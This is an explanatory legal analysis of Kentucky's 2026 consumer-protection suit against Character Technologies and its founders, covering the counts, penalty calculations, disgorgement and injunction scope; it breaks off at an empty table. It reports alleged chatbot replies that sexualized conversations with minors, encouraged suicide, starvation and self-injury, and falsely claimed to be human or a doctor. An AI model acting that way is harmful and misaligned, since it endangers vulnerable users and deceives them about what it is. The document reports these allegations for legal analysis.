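# Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI: the penalties and injunction sought, and the founders as defendants

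## The lawsuit, the company and the people sued

*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the safety of Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. Russell Coleman, Kentucky's attorney general, filed it on January 8, 2026 in Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court in Frankfort, as case 26-CI-00029. He sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana. Coleman accuses all three of misleading the public about the app's dangers to children and of exploiting children's personal data. The lawsuit was the first by a state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

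The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the document that opened the lawsuit and set out the state's claims, became public in two versions. Many passages in the January version were redacted because Coleman's office had drawn on internal documents that Character Technologies handed over and marked confidential. State law limits what the attorney general may disclose from a consumer-protection investigation, and the office had also signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Coleman filed the full text on October 7, 2026, as Horwitz reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). Both versions consist of allegations that the state would have to prove.

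### The app and its founders

Character.AI users pick a character and write to it or, since June 2024, talk to it aloud. The characters include celebrities, historical figures, heroes of films and children's programs, and characters that users create by supplying a name, a description and some sample dialogue. They all run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a passage word by word. The model predicts the character's reply from its description and the conversation so far. The company designed the app for entertainment and did not optimize it for factual accuracy. The app is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription adds features such as better memory.

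In January 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Coleman said Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users and, as of August 2025, more than 100 million characters. He said the active users included "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians, thousands of them under 18, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*.

Shazeer and De Freitas were principal engineers at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. They left and founded Character Technologies in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had developed (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Shazeer became chief executive and De Freitas president. They opened the app to the public on the web on September 16, 2022, and on phones in May 2023.

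Coleman gives a different order of events for the departure. He says Google decided against releasing LaMDA after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and that the founders then left to sell similar technology despite the warning. But Coleman also says the company was founded in 2021, so the founders could not have learned of the controversy while working at Google. They could still have known about it before they launched the app in September 2022. Coleman can also point to Google's decision not to release Meena, an earlier chatbot that De Freitas helped invent.

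In August 2024, Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google, and Google took a non-exclusive license to the company's language model, so Character Technologies could keep using it. The company did not disclose what Google paid, according to Reuters' *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (2024), but Nolan puts the figure at $2.7 billion. Shazeer personally made hundreds of millions of dollars and returned as a vice president, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. In the same report, the Journal described Shazeer's return as Google's main reason for the deal, according to Shibu's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*. By January 2026, Shazeer was co-leading Gemini, Google's flagship AI model, and De Freitas was a research scientist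 at Google DeepMind.

Google did not take over the company. While the deal was under antitrust scrutiny, Fortune (2025) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that Google has "no ownership stake" in Character.AI. Kentucky did not sue Google. The founders had left Character Technologies about 17 months before Coleman filed, and several of the conversations he cites date from 2025, after they left.

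### A suit on the public's behalf

Kentucky's case is a civil enforcement action, a lawsuit in which a public official asks a court to enforce a law against someone accused of breaking it. Because it is civil, nobody risks prison or a criminal record. Coleman is suing mainly under the Consumer Protection Act, Kentucky's law against unfair, false, misleading or deceptive business practices. It allows the attorney general to sue, even without an injured client, whenever there is reason to believe that a person "is using, has used, or is about to use" such a practice and a suit would be in the public interest. Coleman also invokes *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), a state's traditional power to sue to protect its residents' well-being.

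Kentucky asks for civil penalties, an injunction, and the defendants' profits from the alleged conduct. A civil penalty is money a defendant pays to the state as noncriminal punishment for breaking a law. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it is permanent when the court issues it as part of its final judgment. An injured person who sues privately usually seeks damages instead, which is money to make up for that person's loss.

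Several families had sued Character Technologies before Kentucky did, claiming negligence, wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death case in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had exchanged sexualized messages with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Two Texas families sued that December. One family said a chatbot had sent their 17-year-old son messages that encouraged self-harm and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Families in Colorado and New York sued in September 2025.

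In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed "in principle" to settle multiple lawsuits brought by families, including Garcia's. Nolan reported the agreement on the day Kentucky filed its suit. The companies disclosed no terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. Kentucky was not a party to the families' suits, so the settlements did not resolve its claims.

### The five counts

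A count is a separate legal claim within a complaint. Coleman brings five, each against the company and both founders:

1. Deceptive practices: they presented the app as safe and suitable for children while knowing of harmful conversations, in breach of the Consumer Protection Act.
2. Unfair use of children's data: they drew children into revealing personal matters and used the conversations to improve the language model and earn subscription fees, in breach of the same act.
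3. Consumer Data Protection Act: they collect children's data without verifiable parental consent, contrary to Kentucky's new privacy law.
4. Other privacy provisions: they stored children's chats without parental consent or adequate security, contrary to two further privacy statutes and the state constitution.
5. Unjust enrichment: they hold profits that, under a rule of judge-made law, it would be unfair to let them keep.

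In the third count, Coleman asks only for a declaration that the defendants' conduct will violate the Consumer Data Protection Act if they continue, and for an order to prevent that. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, one week before the suit. News coverage suggested a broader claim; The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* describes the defendants as accused of violating the act.

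Most of the factual allegations support the first count, which depends on showing that the app did not behave as the defendants told the public it did. Coleman quotes a promise on a company web page from early 2024 that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others." He also quotes Karandeep Anand, the chief executive in 2025, on the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment.

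### The alleged harms and the company's answer

Coleman contrasts those assurances with a long list of harms. He alleges that chatbots held sexual conversations with minors, encouraged suicide, self-injury, disordered eating and drug use, and gave mental health advice under titles such as "psychologist" or "doctor." He says some claimed to be real people, contradicting the company's on-screen disclaimer. Drawing on the families' suits, he describes at length the deaths of Setzer and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents sued in Colorado. Peralta mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times in her chats, according to the CBS program *60 Minutes*, and the app never alerted her parents. The October text added transcripts, including one in which a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation, and another in which a chatbot encouraged a user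 who was thinking of self-injury. Horwitz points out that the circumstances of these chats are unclear and that the filing does not give every user's age, though Coleman says at least some were children. Adults testing the app could have provoked such replies on purpose, so the transcripts are better evidence of what the chatbots could produce than of what children in Kentucky ordinarily saw.

In the company's first reply, a spokesperson told Kentucky Lantern that it was reviewing the allegations and that the safety of its users, "including younger audiences," was its highest priority. The spokesperson said the company had been in regular contact with Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that the state had chosen to sue. The spokesperson also said the company's removal of open-ended chat for users under 18 went "much further than the law requires."

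That change came after a series of smaller ones. On the day of Garcia's suit in October 2024, the company announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases, and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024 it restricted minors to characters that its staff had reviewed, and in March 2025 it began to offer parents statistics on their children's use, but not the content of the chats. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would remove open-ended chat for minors by November 25, and that until then it would limit their chats, starting at two hours a day. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company gave questions from regulators as part of the reason. The company also introduced an age-assurance system, which checks or estimates a user's age. It had previously relied on the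 birthdate users entered. Minors kept other features, including Stories, in which a user sets up a scene between AI characters.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the removal a "good first step" but asked how the company would verify ages and how a sudden cut-off would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. Coleman calls the age checks ineffective, but his evidence is weak. He pleads the claim "upon information and belief," meaning that he believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand. He also cites *60 Minutes*, whose researchers got in with a false age, but he says only that their test came after the company announced changes, so they may have run it before the November deadline. His second criticism, that the company made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them at any time, is better supported. Forty attorneys general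 raised the same concern about a future buyer of the app in October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Timeline

- 2021: Shazeer and De Freitas leave Google and found Character Technologies.
- September 16, 2022: Character.AI opens to the public on the web.
- August 2024: Google licenses the company's technology and rehires both founders.
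- October 22, 2024: Megan Garcia sues in Florida.
- November 25, 2025: the company's deadline for ending open-ended chat for users under 18.
- January 8, 2026: Kentucky sues the company and the founders.
- October 7, 2026: Coleman files the complaint without redactions.
- October 12, 2026: Character Technologies announces that it has filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process for companies that cannot carry on under their debts. Its chief executive blames "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).
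- October 14, 2026: the 40 attorneys general file a notice in the bankruptcy, asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale.
- December 2, 2026: the company names the winners of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models, and an affiliate of Disney bid $20 million for a license and certain other assets.
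- December 7 and 8, 2026: dates of the Delaware court hearing on whether to approve both deals, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

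## The penalties and repayments Kentucky asked for in January 2026

Coleman did not name a total when he sued. The complaint's prayer for relief, the list of orders he wants from the court, includes four requests for money: $2,000 for each willful violation of the Consumer Protection Act, disgorgement of the defendants' "ill-gotten gains" (an order to give up profits made by unlawful conduct), the state's costs and attorneys' fees, and interest for the time before judgment. The size of the penalty depends mostly on what a court would count as one violation, so the maximum could be thousands of dollars or hundreds of millions.

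### What the statutes allow

The penalty comes from KRS 367.990, the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes that sets punishments for consumer-protection offenses. When Coleman sued, subsection (2) allowed the attorney general to recover "not more than two thousand dollars ($2,000) per violation" from anyone who willfully broke the act, according to Justia's *367.990 Penalties* (2025). Coleman correctly describes the penalty as "up to $2,000" in the body of the complaint, but in the prayer he asks for the full amount for each violation. The same subsection raised the maximum to $10,000 for conduct directed at especially vulnerable people aged 60 or older. It had no such increase for children, so the $2,000 maximum applies in a case about harm to minors.

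Coleman also cites subsection (1), which sets a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation of an injunction. This penalty would apply only if the court issued an injunction and a defendant then violated it, so it cannot cover anything the defendants did before the lawsuit.

The request for attorneys' fees has a weaker legal basis. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, and KRS 367.990 contains no fee provision. The Consumer Data Protection Act contains one, but Coleman makes only a narrow claim under it. Lawyers from Motley Rice, a private firm, signed the complaint alongside his staff.

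Kentucky's Supreme Court held in *Nucor Corp. v. General Electric Co.* (1991) that a winning party is entitled to interest only on a sum that was fixed or easy to calculate beforehand. The trial judge decides whether to award interest on other sums. A civil penalty has no amount until the court sets it, so the request for interest fits repaid subscription fees better than penalties.

### Differences between the counts and the prayer

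Coleman asks for restitution in the first two counts, both under the Consumer Protection Act, but not in the prayer. Restitution is an order to return money to the people who lost it, who here would mainly be paying subscribers. He bases the request on KRS 367.190, which deals with injunctions, and on KRS 367.990. He does not cite KRS 367.200 for the request, though that section contains the act's power to restore money to consumers.

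The other privacy counts have similar gaps. In the fourth count, Coleman asks for civil penalties without naming an amount or a law that sets one. In the prayer, he requests penalties only under the Consumer Protection Act. He also requests a declaration there that covers the Consumer Protection Act, the common law and unjust enrichment, but not the Consumer Data Protection Act, the subject of the third count.

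These omissions probably matter little in a contested case. Coleman twice asks for any other relief the court considers just, and Kentucky's civil rules let a judge grant whatever the winning side is entitled to, even if it did not ask. The exception is a default judgment, which a court enters against a defendant who fails to respond and which cannot differ in kind from what the plaintiff requested. Kentucky would therefore have more trouble winning restitution from a defendant who never answered.

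### Why the data-law claim carries no penalty

Before suing a business under the Consumer Data Protection Act, the attorney general must send it written notice of the provisions at issue, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *367.3627 Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024). The business then has 30 days to cure the violation and state in writing that it has done so and will commit no more. If it does both, the attorney general cannot sue for money. If the violation continues, or the business breaks its written promise, he can seek up to $7,500 for each continued violation.

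Nobody could violate the act before January 1, 2026. A notice sent that day would have given the company until January 31 to respond, so the state could not claim money under the act on January 8. The statute calls the $7,500 "damages," but the Kentucky Attorney General's *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act* describes it as a civil penalty. The legislature used the same term when it directed the money into a fund that the attorney general's office administers, according to Justia's *367.3629 Consumer privacy fund* (2025).

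Limiting the count to a declaration and future relief may not save it. The act requires notice before "any action for violation", not just before a claim for money, and Coleman mentions no notice in the count. He could answer that he is asking only about future conduct and is not yet suing over a violation. That answer would be easier to accept if he had filed in December, before the act applied. By January 8, any failure to comply was already a violation.

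Kentucky would also have to show that the act covers the company. It applies to a business that, in a calendar year, handles the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, or of 25,000 if more than half its revenue comes from selling data, according to CCIA's *Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act Summary* (2024). Only Kentucky residents count as consumers. Coleman's figure of "tens of thousands" of active Kentucky users would fall short of 100,000, though the total also includes former users whose data the company still stores. The special protection he relies on covers data from "known" children under 13. The company could say that it did not know which users were that young, but Coleman alleges that the defendants tracked use by age group, including children under 13.

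### What makes a violation willful

The most useful Kentucky ruling on willfulness and on counting violations under the Consumer Protection Act's penalty provisions is *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky*, which Judge Maze (2019) wrote for a unanimous panel of the Kentucky Court of Appeals. The university, a career college, had advertised its graduates' employment rate on its website. That rate included graduates working outside their field of study, so it was usually much higher than the placement rate the college reported to its accreditor.

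The college argued that a violation is willful only if the violator intended to deceive or injure consumers. The court disagreed and accepted a dictionary definition under which "inexcusable carelessness" is enough. The college also wanted the stricter standard of proof that applies to fraud, but the court held that the state has to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The state does not have to prove that anyone was deceived.

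This standard is fairly low, which helps Kentucky's case. Coleman could try to show that Character Technologies kept promising a safe product while reports of harmful conversations came in. He does not have to show that the company wanted to hurt children. He cites, for instance, complaints that users sent in March and June 2025, after the company had announced new safeguards. He also quotes Shazeer's explanation in April 2023 of why he left Google: "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can." A judge might see that remark as a sign of carelessness or as ordinary talk from a startup founder.

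The college case could also help the defendants. In February 2011 the college added an explanation of how it calculated the rate. The trial judge found the revised page still unlawful but no longer willfully so, and imposed no penalty for the months it stayed up. Character Technologies could argue that its own disclosures should be treated the same way, because in late 2024 it strengthened the notice that its characters are not real people and the warning not to rely on them for professional advice. If a court accepted the comparison, the penalties would fall mainly on the period before those changes. That would be worse for Shazeer and De Freitas than for the company's later managers, because the founders ran the company until August 2024.

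### What counts as one violation

The attorney general in the college case wanted $2,000 for every day the employment rate stayed online. The trial judge accepted the daily count but set the amount at $20 a day, for a total of $22,960 over 1,148 days. At the $2,000 maximum, the total would have been about $2.3 million.

The Court of Appeals rejected the daily count. The legislature had written per-day penalties into other laws, including another subsection of KRS 367.990, but not into this one. Maze held that each violation requires a "separate, affirmative act" or decision by the defendant. A newspaper advertisement can count each time it runs, because the advertiser decides each time to run it. A web page counts once when the owner publishes it and again whenever the owner edits or adds substantive material related to the misleading claim, but not for each day it stays online. The court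 took this approach from defamation law, which treats the original online publication as a single wrong. It sent the case back for the trial judge to count the relevant edits. The attorney general had alleged hundreds of changes in that part of the website.

Under this rule, Kentucky's safest approach is to count each statement as a violation. Coleman lists six entries of public assurances, from Shazeer's remark on a podcast in January 2023 that the app would help "people who are lonely or depressed" to comments by Anand in October 2025. Six violations would bring at most $12,000 in penalties. Several entries contain more than one promise, and later edits to the company's web pages would add to the count, but a large sum would still be hard to reach. Violations are even harder to count for Coleman's allegation that the defendants failed to disclose the app's dangers, because failing to correct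 something is not a separate act.

Counting by user would produce far more violations. Kentucky could argue that each sign-up was a separate transaction in which the company offered a supposedly safe product to another person. The 2019 opinion leaves some room for this, because the court said judges may use "some creativity" in defining a violation and wanted penalties large enough to deter. But the company made no new decision when a user signed up automatically, which weakens the argument. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of users, since one person can open several.

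Counting by chat raises the same difficulty, because nobody at the company decides on each reply. But another part of Coleman's case would help him here. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so Coleman argues that the chatbots' replies are the company's own content. If he is right, the company has arguably made another deceptive statement each time a chatbot poses as a doctor. A middle course would be to treat each release of a substantially changed model or safety filter like an edit to a misleading web page. That would follow the 2019 reasoning more closely than counting chats, and would probably give a number in the dozens or hundreds.

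### The New Mexico verdict against Meta

A jury in Santa Fe faced a similar problem in March 2026 and counted violations by person. New Mexico had sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under its Unfair Practices Act, which allows up to $5,000 per violation. The jury agreed that Meta had made misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported.

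New Mexico's lawyers asked for more than $2 billion from Meta. They based the figure on 207,800 monthly teenage users in the state, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). At $5,000 per user for each of two claims, that comes to $2.08 billion. The jury also chose the maximum of $5,000 but counted only 37,500 users on each claim, which made 75,000 violations and a penalty of $375 million. KANW notes that 37,500 is a quarter of the state's teenagers. One juror said the number was the jury's estimate of how many had been affected, according to Quartz. Meta said it would appeal.

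After a second phase of the New Mexico trial, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million toward young people's mental health, on top of the penalty, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). That award rested on a public nuisance claim, which Coleman did not bring and which does not depend on counting violations.

The verdict does not bind a Kentucky court, and its way of counting violations is hard to reconcile with the 2019 ruling. The jury in effect counted each affected teenager as a violation, but a Kentucky judge following Maze would have to ask what Meta did separately for each teenager.

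### An illustration in dollars

The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate what Kentucky would win. Forty attorneys general cited 21.6 million US accounts on Character.AI in their October 2026 notice in the company's bankruptcy, including 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Kentucky has about 1.35% of the US population. If its share of accounts is the same, it has about 292,000 accounts, including about 28,000 belonging to declared minors.

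| What counts as a violation | Number | Total at $2,000 each | Total at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 10 (assumed) | $20,000 | $200 |
| An account with a declared age under 18 | about 28,000 | about $57 million | about $570,000 |
| Any account | about 292,000 | about $583 million | about $5.8 million |

The last column uses the amount the trial judge chose in the college case, before the appeal. It shows that judges can go far below the maximum.

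The account figures could be too high or too low. Some people have several accounts, and some signed up without ever seeing a promise about safety. Minors who entered a false age are missing from the middle row. The totals also assume one violation per account. Coleman brings two counts under the Consumer Protection Act, and if a court imposed penalties on both for every account, as the New Mexico jury did for every user, the totals would double. The totals don't account for whether Kentucky could collect such sums from a bankrupt company.

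### The April 2026 change in the counting rule

The Kentucky General Assembly rewrote the penalty provision while the case was pending. *367.990 Penalties*, in force since April 27, 2026, keeps the $2,000 ceiling but moves it to subsection (26) and adds a rule for counting violations. Each consumer to whom a business "directed, communicated, or applied" an unlawful practice now counts as a separate violation, as does each transaction (including each communication) and each distinct practice. A continuing practice not linked to an identifiable person or transaction counts as one violation per day. The new text also lists factors a judge or jury may consider when setting the amount, including good faith, the severity of the injury, the profit from the conduct and the defendant's ability to pay.

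Kentucky could have defended the account-based totals much more easily if this rule had been in force from the start. But Kentucky statutes do not apply to past conduct unless the legislature expressly says so, and there is no sign that it did here. The change was part of House Bill 869, which also covered inheritance tax, driving tests and other subjects, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *General Assembly Action 2026 Regular Session* (2026). The new penalty text has no retroactivity clause, and the bill does not appear in the Kentucky General Assembly's index of retroactive bills, *Retroactive Legislation* (2026).

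Coleman could argue that the amendment only clarified what the old law meant. That argument would be hard to win on daily counting, since the Court of Appeals rejected that method because the old law lacked the words the legislature has now added.

If the new rule covers only conduct from April 27 onward, it applies to the company but not to the founders, who had left 20 months earlier. It also would not cover the years before the company's November 2025 deadline for ending open-ended chat for minors. If one continuing practice counts as one violation per day, the total from April 27 to October 12, when the company announced its bankruptcy, is 169 violations, with a maximum penalty of $338,000.

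### The constitutional limit on fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the ban applies to the states. Section 17 of Kentucky's constitution also prohibits excessive fines. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. In that case, the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking the cash out of the country. A civil penalty counts as a fine if it serves at least partly as punishment. Kentucky's 2026 text describes the penalties as "intended to punish and deter," so they clearly meet that test.

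A $583 million penalty would be an obvious target for such a challenge. It is about eleven times the $52 million that the two winning bidders offered for the company's assets in December 2026. Kentucky's best reply would be that a court should consider each violation separately, and that $2,000 is a modest penalty for misleading a family about a danger to their child. Colorado's Supreme Court took roughly that view in *Colorado Department of Labor and Employment v. Dami Hospitality* (2019), a case about daily fines that had grown to $841,200. It told the lower courts to judge each day's fine rather than the total. But it also told them to consider the business's ability to pay, which would not help a state suing a company on its way into bankruptcy. Kentucky's courts do not have to follow the Colorado decision.

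### Disgorgement and the founders' money from Google

Coleman bases his request for disgorgement on his fifth count, unjust enrichment. In *Jones v. Sparks* (2009), the Kentucky Court of Appeals listed three elements: the defendant received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense, appreciated the benefit, and unfairly kept it without paying for its value.

The first element is awkward for a state because the residents, who are not the plaintiff, gave the company the benefits Coleman describes, and the state gave it nothing. He alleges that residents provided "a monetizable audience and sensitive personal data," as well as subscription fees. He tries to address the problem by suing on their behalf, under his *parens patriae* power and a statute on the attorney general's authority. The second element should be easier, because the company knew it was collecting fees, and Coleman alleges that it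 used the chats to improve its language model.

On the third element, the company could argue that users got the service they signed up for, since subscribers received the extra features and everyone else used the app for free. Because users agree to terms of service when they sign up, it could also rely on *Codell Construction Co. v. Commonwealth* (1977), in which the Court of Appeals held that unjust enrichment does not apply where the parties had an explicit contract and performed it. Coleman would answer that deception undermines the agreement, and that minors can generally back out of their contracts.

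Even if the claim succeeds, the fees recovered may be small. A thousand Kentuckians paying $9.99 a month would have paid about $120,000 a year. Coleman asks for "all proceeds" of the conduct, which could mean revenue rather than profit. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court limited disgorgement in federal securities cases to net profits. The defendants could urge a Kentucky judge to do the same, though the decision does not bind state courts. If the court also ordered restitution, it would presumably not make the company pay the same fees twice.

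The larger sum is what the founders made from the 2024 deal with Google. The prayer for relief covers the gains of all three defendants, which is broad enough to include that money. Kentucky could argue that its children's chats helped train the model, that Google paid to license the model, and that part of the payment went to the founders. But in the count, Coleman names only children's data and subscription fees as the sources of profit, and the founders were paid by Google, not by Kentucky residents. If Google paid mainly for Shazeer's future work, as the Wall Street Journal's account suggests, the money is hard to describe as a gain from deceiving users.

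The amount would be limited even on generous assumptions. If a court attributed the entire reported price of $2.7 billion to the app's users and gave Kentucky a share proportional to its population, the state would receive about $36 million. Kentucky minors' chats must have contributed far less than that to the model's value, and Coleman would need technical evidence to put any figure on their contribution.

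## The court order Kentucky asked for in January 2026

Besides money, Coleman asked for a permanent injunction in items B and C of the prayer for relief. Item B would forbid "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices" in creating, designing, promoting and distributing Character.AI in Kentucky. Item C would bar the defendants from continuing their existing violations of the Consumer Protection Act.

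Neither item B nor item C mentions the privacy laws, although Coleman asks in the third and fourth counts for orders to stop the unlawful handling of children's data. The omission probably matters little, because his second count treats the exploitation of that data as an unfair practice under the Consumer Protection Act, so the two items already cover much of it.

How much the order would change the app depends on whether it bans only deceptive practices or unfair ones too. The company could satisfy a ban on deception largely by dropping its promises of safety and warning parents plainly about the risks. It would also have to stop replies that are themselves deceptive, such as a chatbot's claim to be human. But a chatbot that encourages a child to starve is not necessarily deceiving anyone, so Coleman would need the ban on unfair practices to stop such replies. Unfairness is harder to establish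 because Kentucky law defines "unfair" as "unconscionable," according to the text of KRS 367.170 on USLegal.

### Whom the order would bind

On paper, the order Coleman asked for would bind the three defendants and their employees, officers, directors, agents, successors, assigns (people who take over their rights), affiliates, subsidiaries and "parent or controlling entities," along with anyone acting in concert with them.

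A court does not gain power over people just because its order lists them. In *Commonwealth v. Mountain Truckers Ass'n*, a Franklin Circuit Court order had stopped the state from enforcing parts of a new trucking law, mistakenly including a rule that trucks must cover loose loads. State police cited a trucker under that rule. He paid his fines and later sued for a refund, arguing that the order bound every state officer because the Commonwealth was a party to the earlier case. Judge Clayton (1984) rejected this argument for the Kentucky Court of Appeals. He held that the order bound the agencies in that case and their agents and attorneys, but not police officers and a local court that had no connection to the case and did not know about it. He added that a court would have to strike down an order that tried to bind the whole state government as "overly broad and vague."

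An injunction would cover Character Technologies and the people who run it. It would cover an affiliate or business partner only if that company knew of the order and helped violate it. Google licensed the language model and employs both founders, but that alone would not put it under the order. Whether the order could bind a buyer of the app did not matter in practice until the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the app up for auction.

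Shazeer and De Freitas are defendants, so the order would name them. But they left Character.AI in August 2024, and a ban on deceptive practices involving the app would have little effect on them unless they worked on it again.

### What Coleman did not ask for

Kentucky did not request a temporary order in its prayer for relief, although state law makes one fairly easy to get while a case is pending. Under KRS 367.190, a court must grant the attorney general a restraining order whenever it "reasonably appears" that an unlawful practice will cause someone immediate harm. LEX 18 reported that Coleman obtained one from the same court against Design 1 Group, a solar installer with nearly 200 complaints against it. The lack of a request here seems inconsistent with his statement that "the harm to children remains." He may have left it out because Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended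 chat for minors had passed six weeks before he sued, which would have made immediate harm harder to show.

Coleman did not ask the court to shut the app down either, or to order any particular change to its design. State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* lists only a declaration, an injunction, penalties, disgorgement and legal costs, though its headline could suggest otherwise. The company could still decide to block users in Kentucky if it found an order too expensive to follow.

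### What "dangerous technology" means in the complaint

In paragraph 52, Coleman calls Character.AI "a defective and inherently dangerous technology," and elsewhere "unreasonably dangerous." These phrases come from product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay people injured by their defective goods. Several of the families who sued the company made product-liability claims, but Coleman's five counts do not include one.

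Coleman uses the app's danger to support his consumer-protection claims. If the app was dangerous and the defendants knew it, their promises of safety were false and their silence about the risks was misleading. In paragraph 97, he argues that designing and selling a dangerous product without meaningful warnings is deceptive and unfair because it misrepresents how safe the product is.

With this approach, Kentucky does not have to make the difficult arguments that the app caused a particular child's death or that software counts as a "product," a question on which courts are split. But the approach also gives the state less support for an order to redesign the app. A court could find that the company lied about safety without deciding what a safe design would look like, and the natural remedy would be an order to stop making the false claims.

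### The case for an order despite the voluntary changes

Coleman's stated goals go further than the prayer for relief. In paragraph 54, he says Kentucky wants to make the defendants "durably fix" the product, and in paragraph 114 he asks for an injunction to make sure the technology is "safe going forward." His reason is that the company's own changes are "late, vague, and voluntary" and easy to reverse, as he argues in paragraph 113.

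He also argues that some of the earlier changes did not work. When the company began sending parents weekly statistics in March 2025, journalists found that a child could stop the reports by changing an email address on the account. A child could also open a new account with a false birthdate.

The company could argue that there is little left to forbid because it has already removed the feature behind most of the alleged harm. The argument would not defeat the claim, because KRS 367.190 covers anyone who "has used" an unlawful practice, but it could persuade a judge to issue a narrower order.

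The timing of the changes gives Coleman a good answer. In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers from O'Melveny, a firm that defends companies in such cases, cite the removal of open-ended chat as an example of AI companies changing their practices as state scrutiny grows. A company that makes changes under pressure may undo them once the pressure eases. Under an injunction, undoing them could bring a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, but only if the order specifically required the company to keep them.

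### What KRS 367.190 requires

Courts usually treat an injunction as an exceptional remedy. Clayton quoted a 1932 Kentucky ruling that courts should issue one only to prevent "great and irreparable mischief." A private plaintiff generally must show that money could not repair the harm.

In a consumer-protection case, KRS 367.190 excuses the attorney general from proving irreparable harm or the lack of another remedy, according to Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025). He can go to court with only "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, but to win a permanent injunction, Coleman would still have to prove that the defendants broke it.

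The statute also limits where Coleman can sue. He can sue in Franklin Circuit Court if the parties consent, or in the court of a county where the defendant is based or the unlawful practice took place. He relies on a separate venue law instead, but he could probably meet the statute's requirement too, since people in Franklin County could use the app.

### The objection that the order is too vague

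The most serious legal problem with items B and C is that they are mostly orders for the defendants to obey the law. Kentucky's civil rules require every injunction to be "specific in terms" and to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document.

Justice Lukowsky applied that rule for a unanimous Kentucky Supreme Court in *Fiscal Court, Etc. v. Courier-Journal & Louis. Times Co* (1977). A trial judge had found that Jefferson County's governing body held illegal closed meetings, and had forbidden its members to hold any more meetings that violated the state's open-meetings law. The Supreme Court struck down the order as too broad and too vague. Lukowsky reasoned that one proven violation does not justify putting a defendant at risk of contempt of court for every future violation of the same law, however different from the first.

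Item C is more vulnerable than Item B. It refers to the defendants' "unlawful conduct," and a reader would need the complaint to know what that covers. It also isn't limited to Character.AI, so taken literally it could apply to Shazeer's work on Gemini. Item B is narrower because it names the app and four activities, but it otherwise repeats the words of the statute, so a product manager couldn't tell from it whether a character called "Therapist" was allowed.

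Kentucky would probably reply that the rule applies to the order a judge signs, not to the request in a complaint. After a trial, the judge could write specific terms based on what the state had proved. In *Jefferson County Board of Education v. Courier-Journal* (1977), Judge Lester, writing for the Court of Appeals, upheld most of such an order against a school board that had discussed several matters behind closed doors. As Lester read it, the order barred the board from holding closed sessions on the sale of a particular school building without proper notice, from holding them on most questions about a television channel it ran, and from relying on one blanket notice for all its closed meetings. A month later, Lukowsky cited that order as an example of one drawn narrowly enough.

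These two cases suggest that Kentucky could get a valid injunction, but that its terms would depend on the evidence. Proof that the company misled parents about its filters would support a term about the filters or what the company says about them, but not a general duty to treat consumers fairly.

### Terms an order could contain

Coleman alleges at least five defects that a judge could address with specific instructions. The terms in the last column are illustrations, and Coleman did not propose any of them.

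| Alleged defect | What Coleman describes | A possible term |
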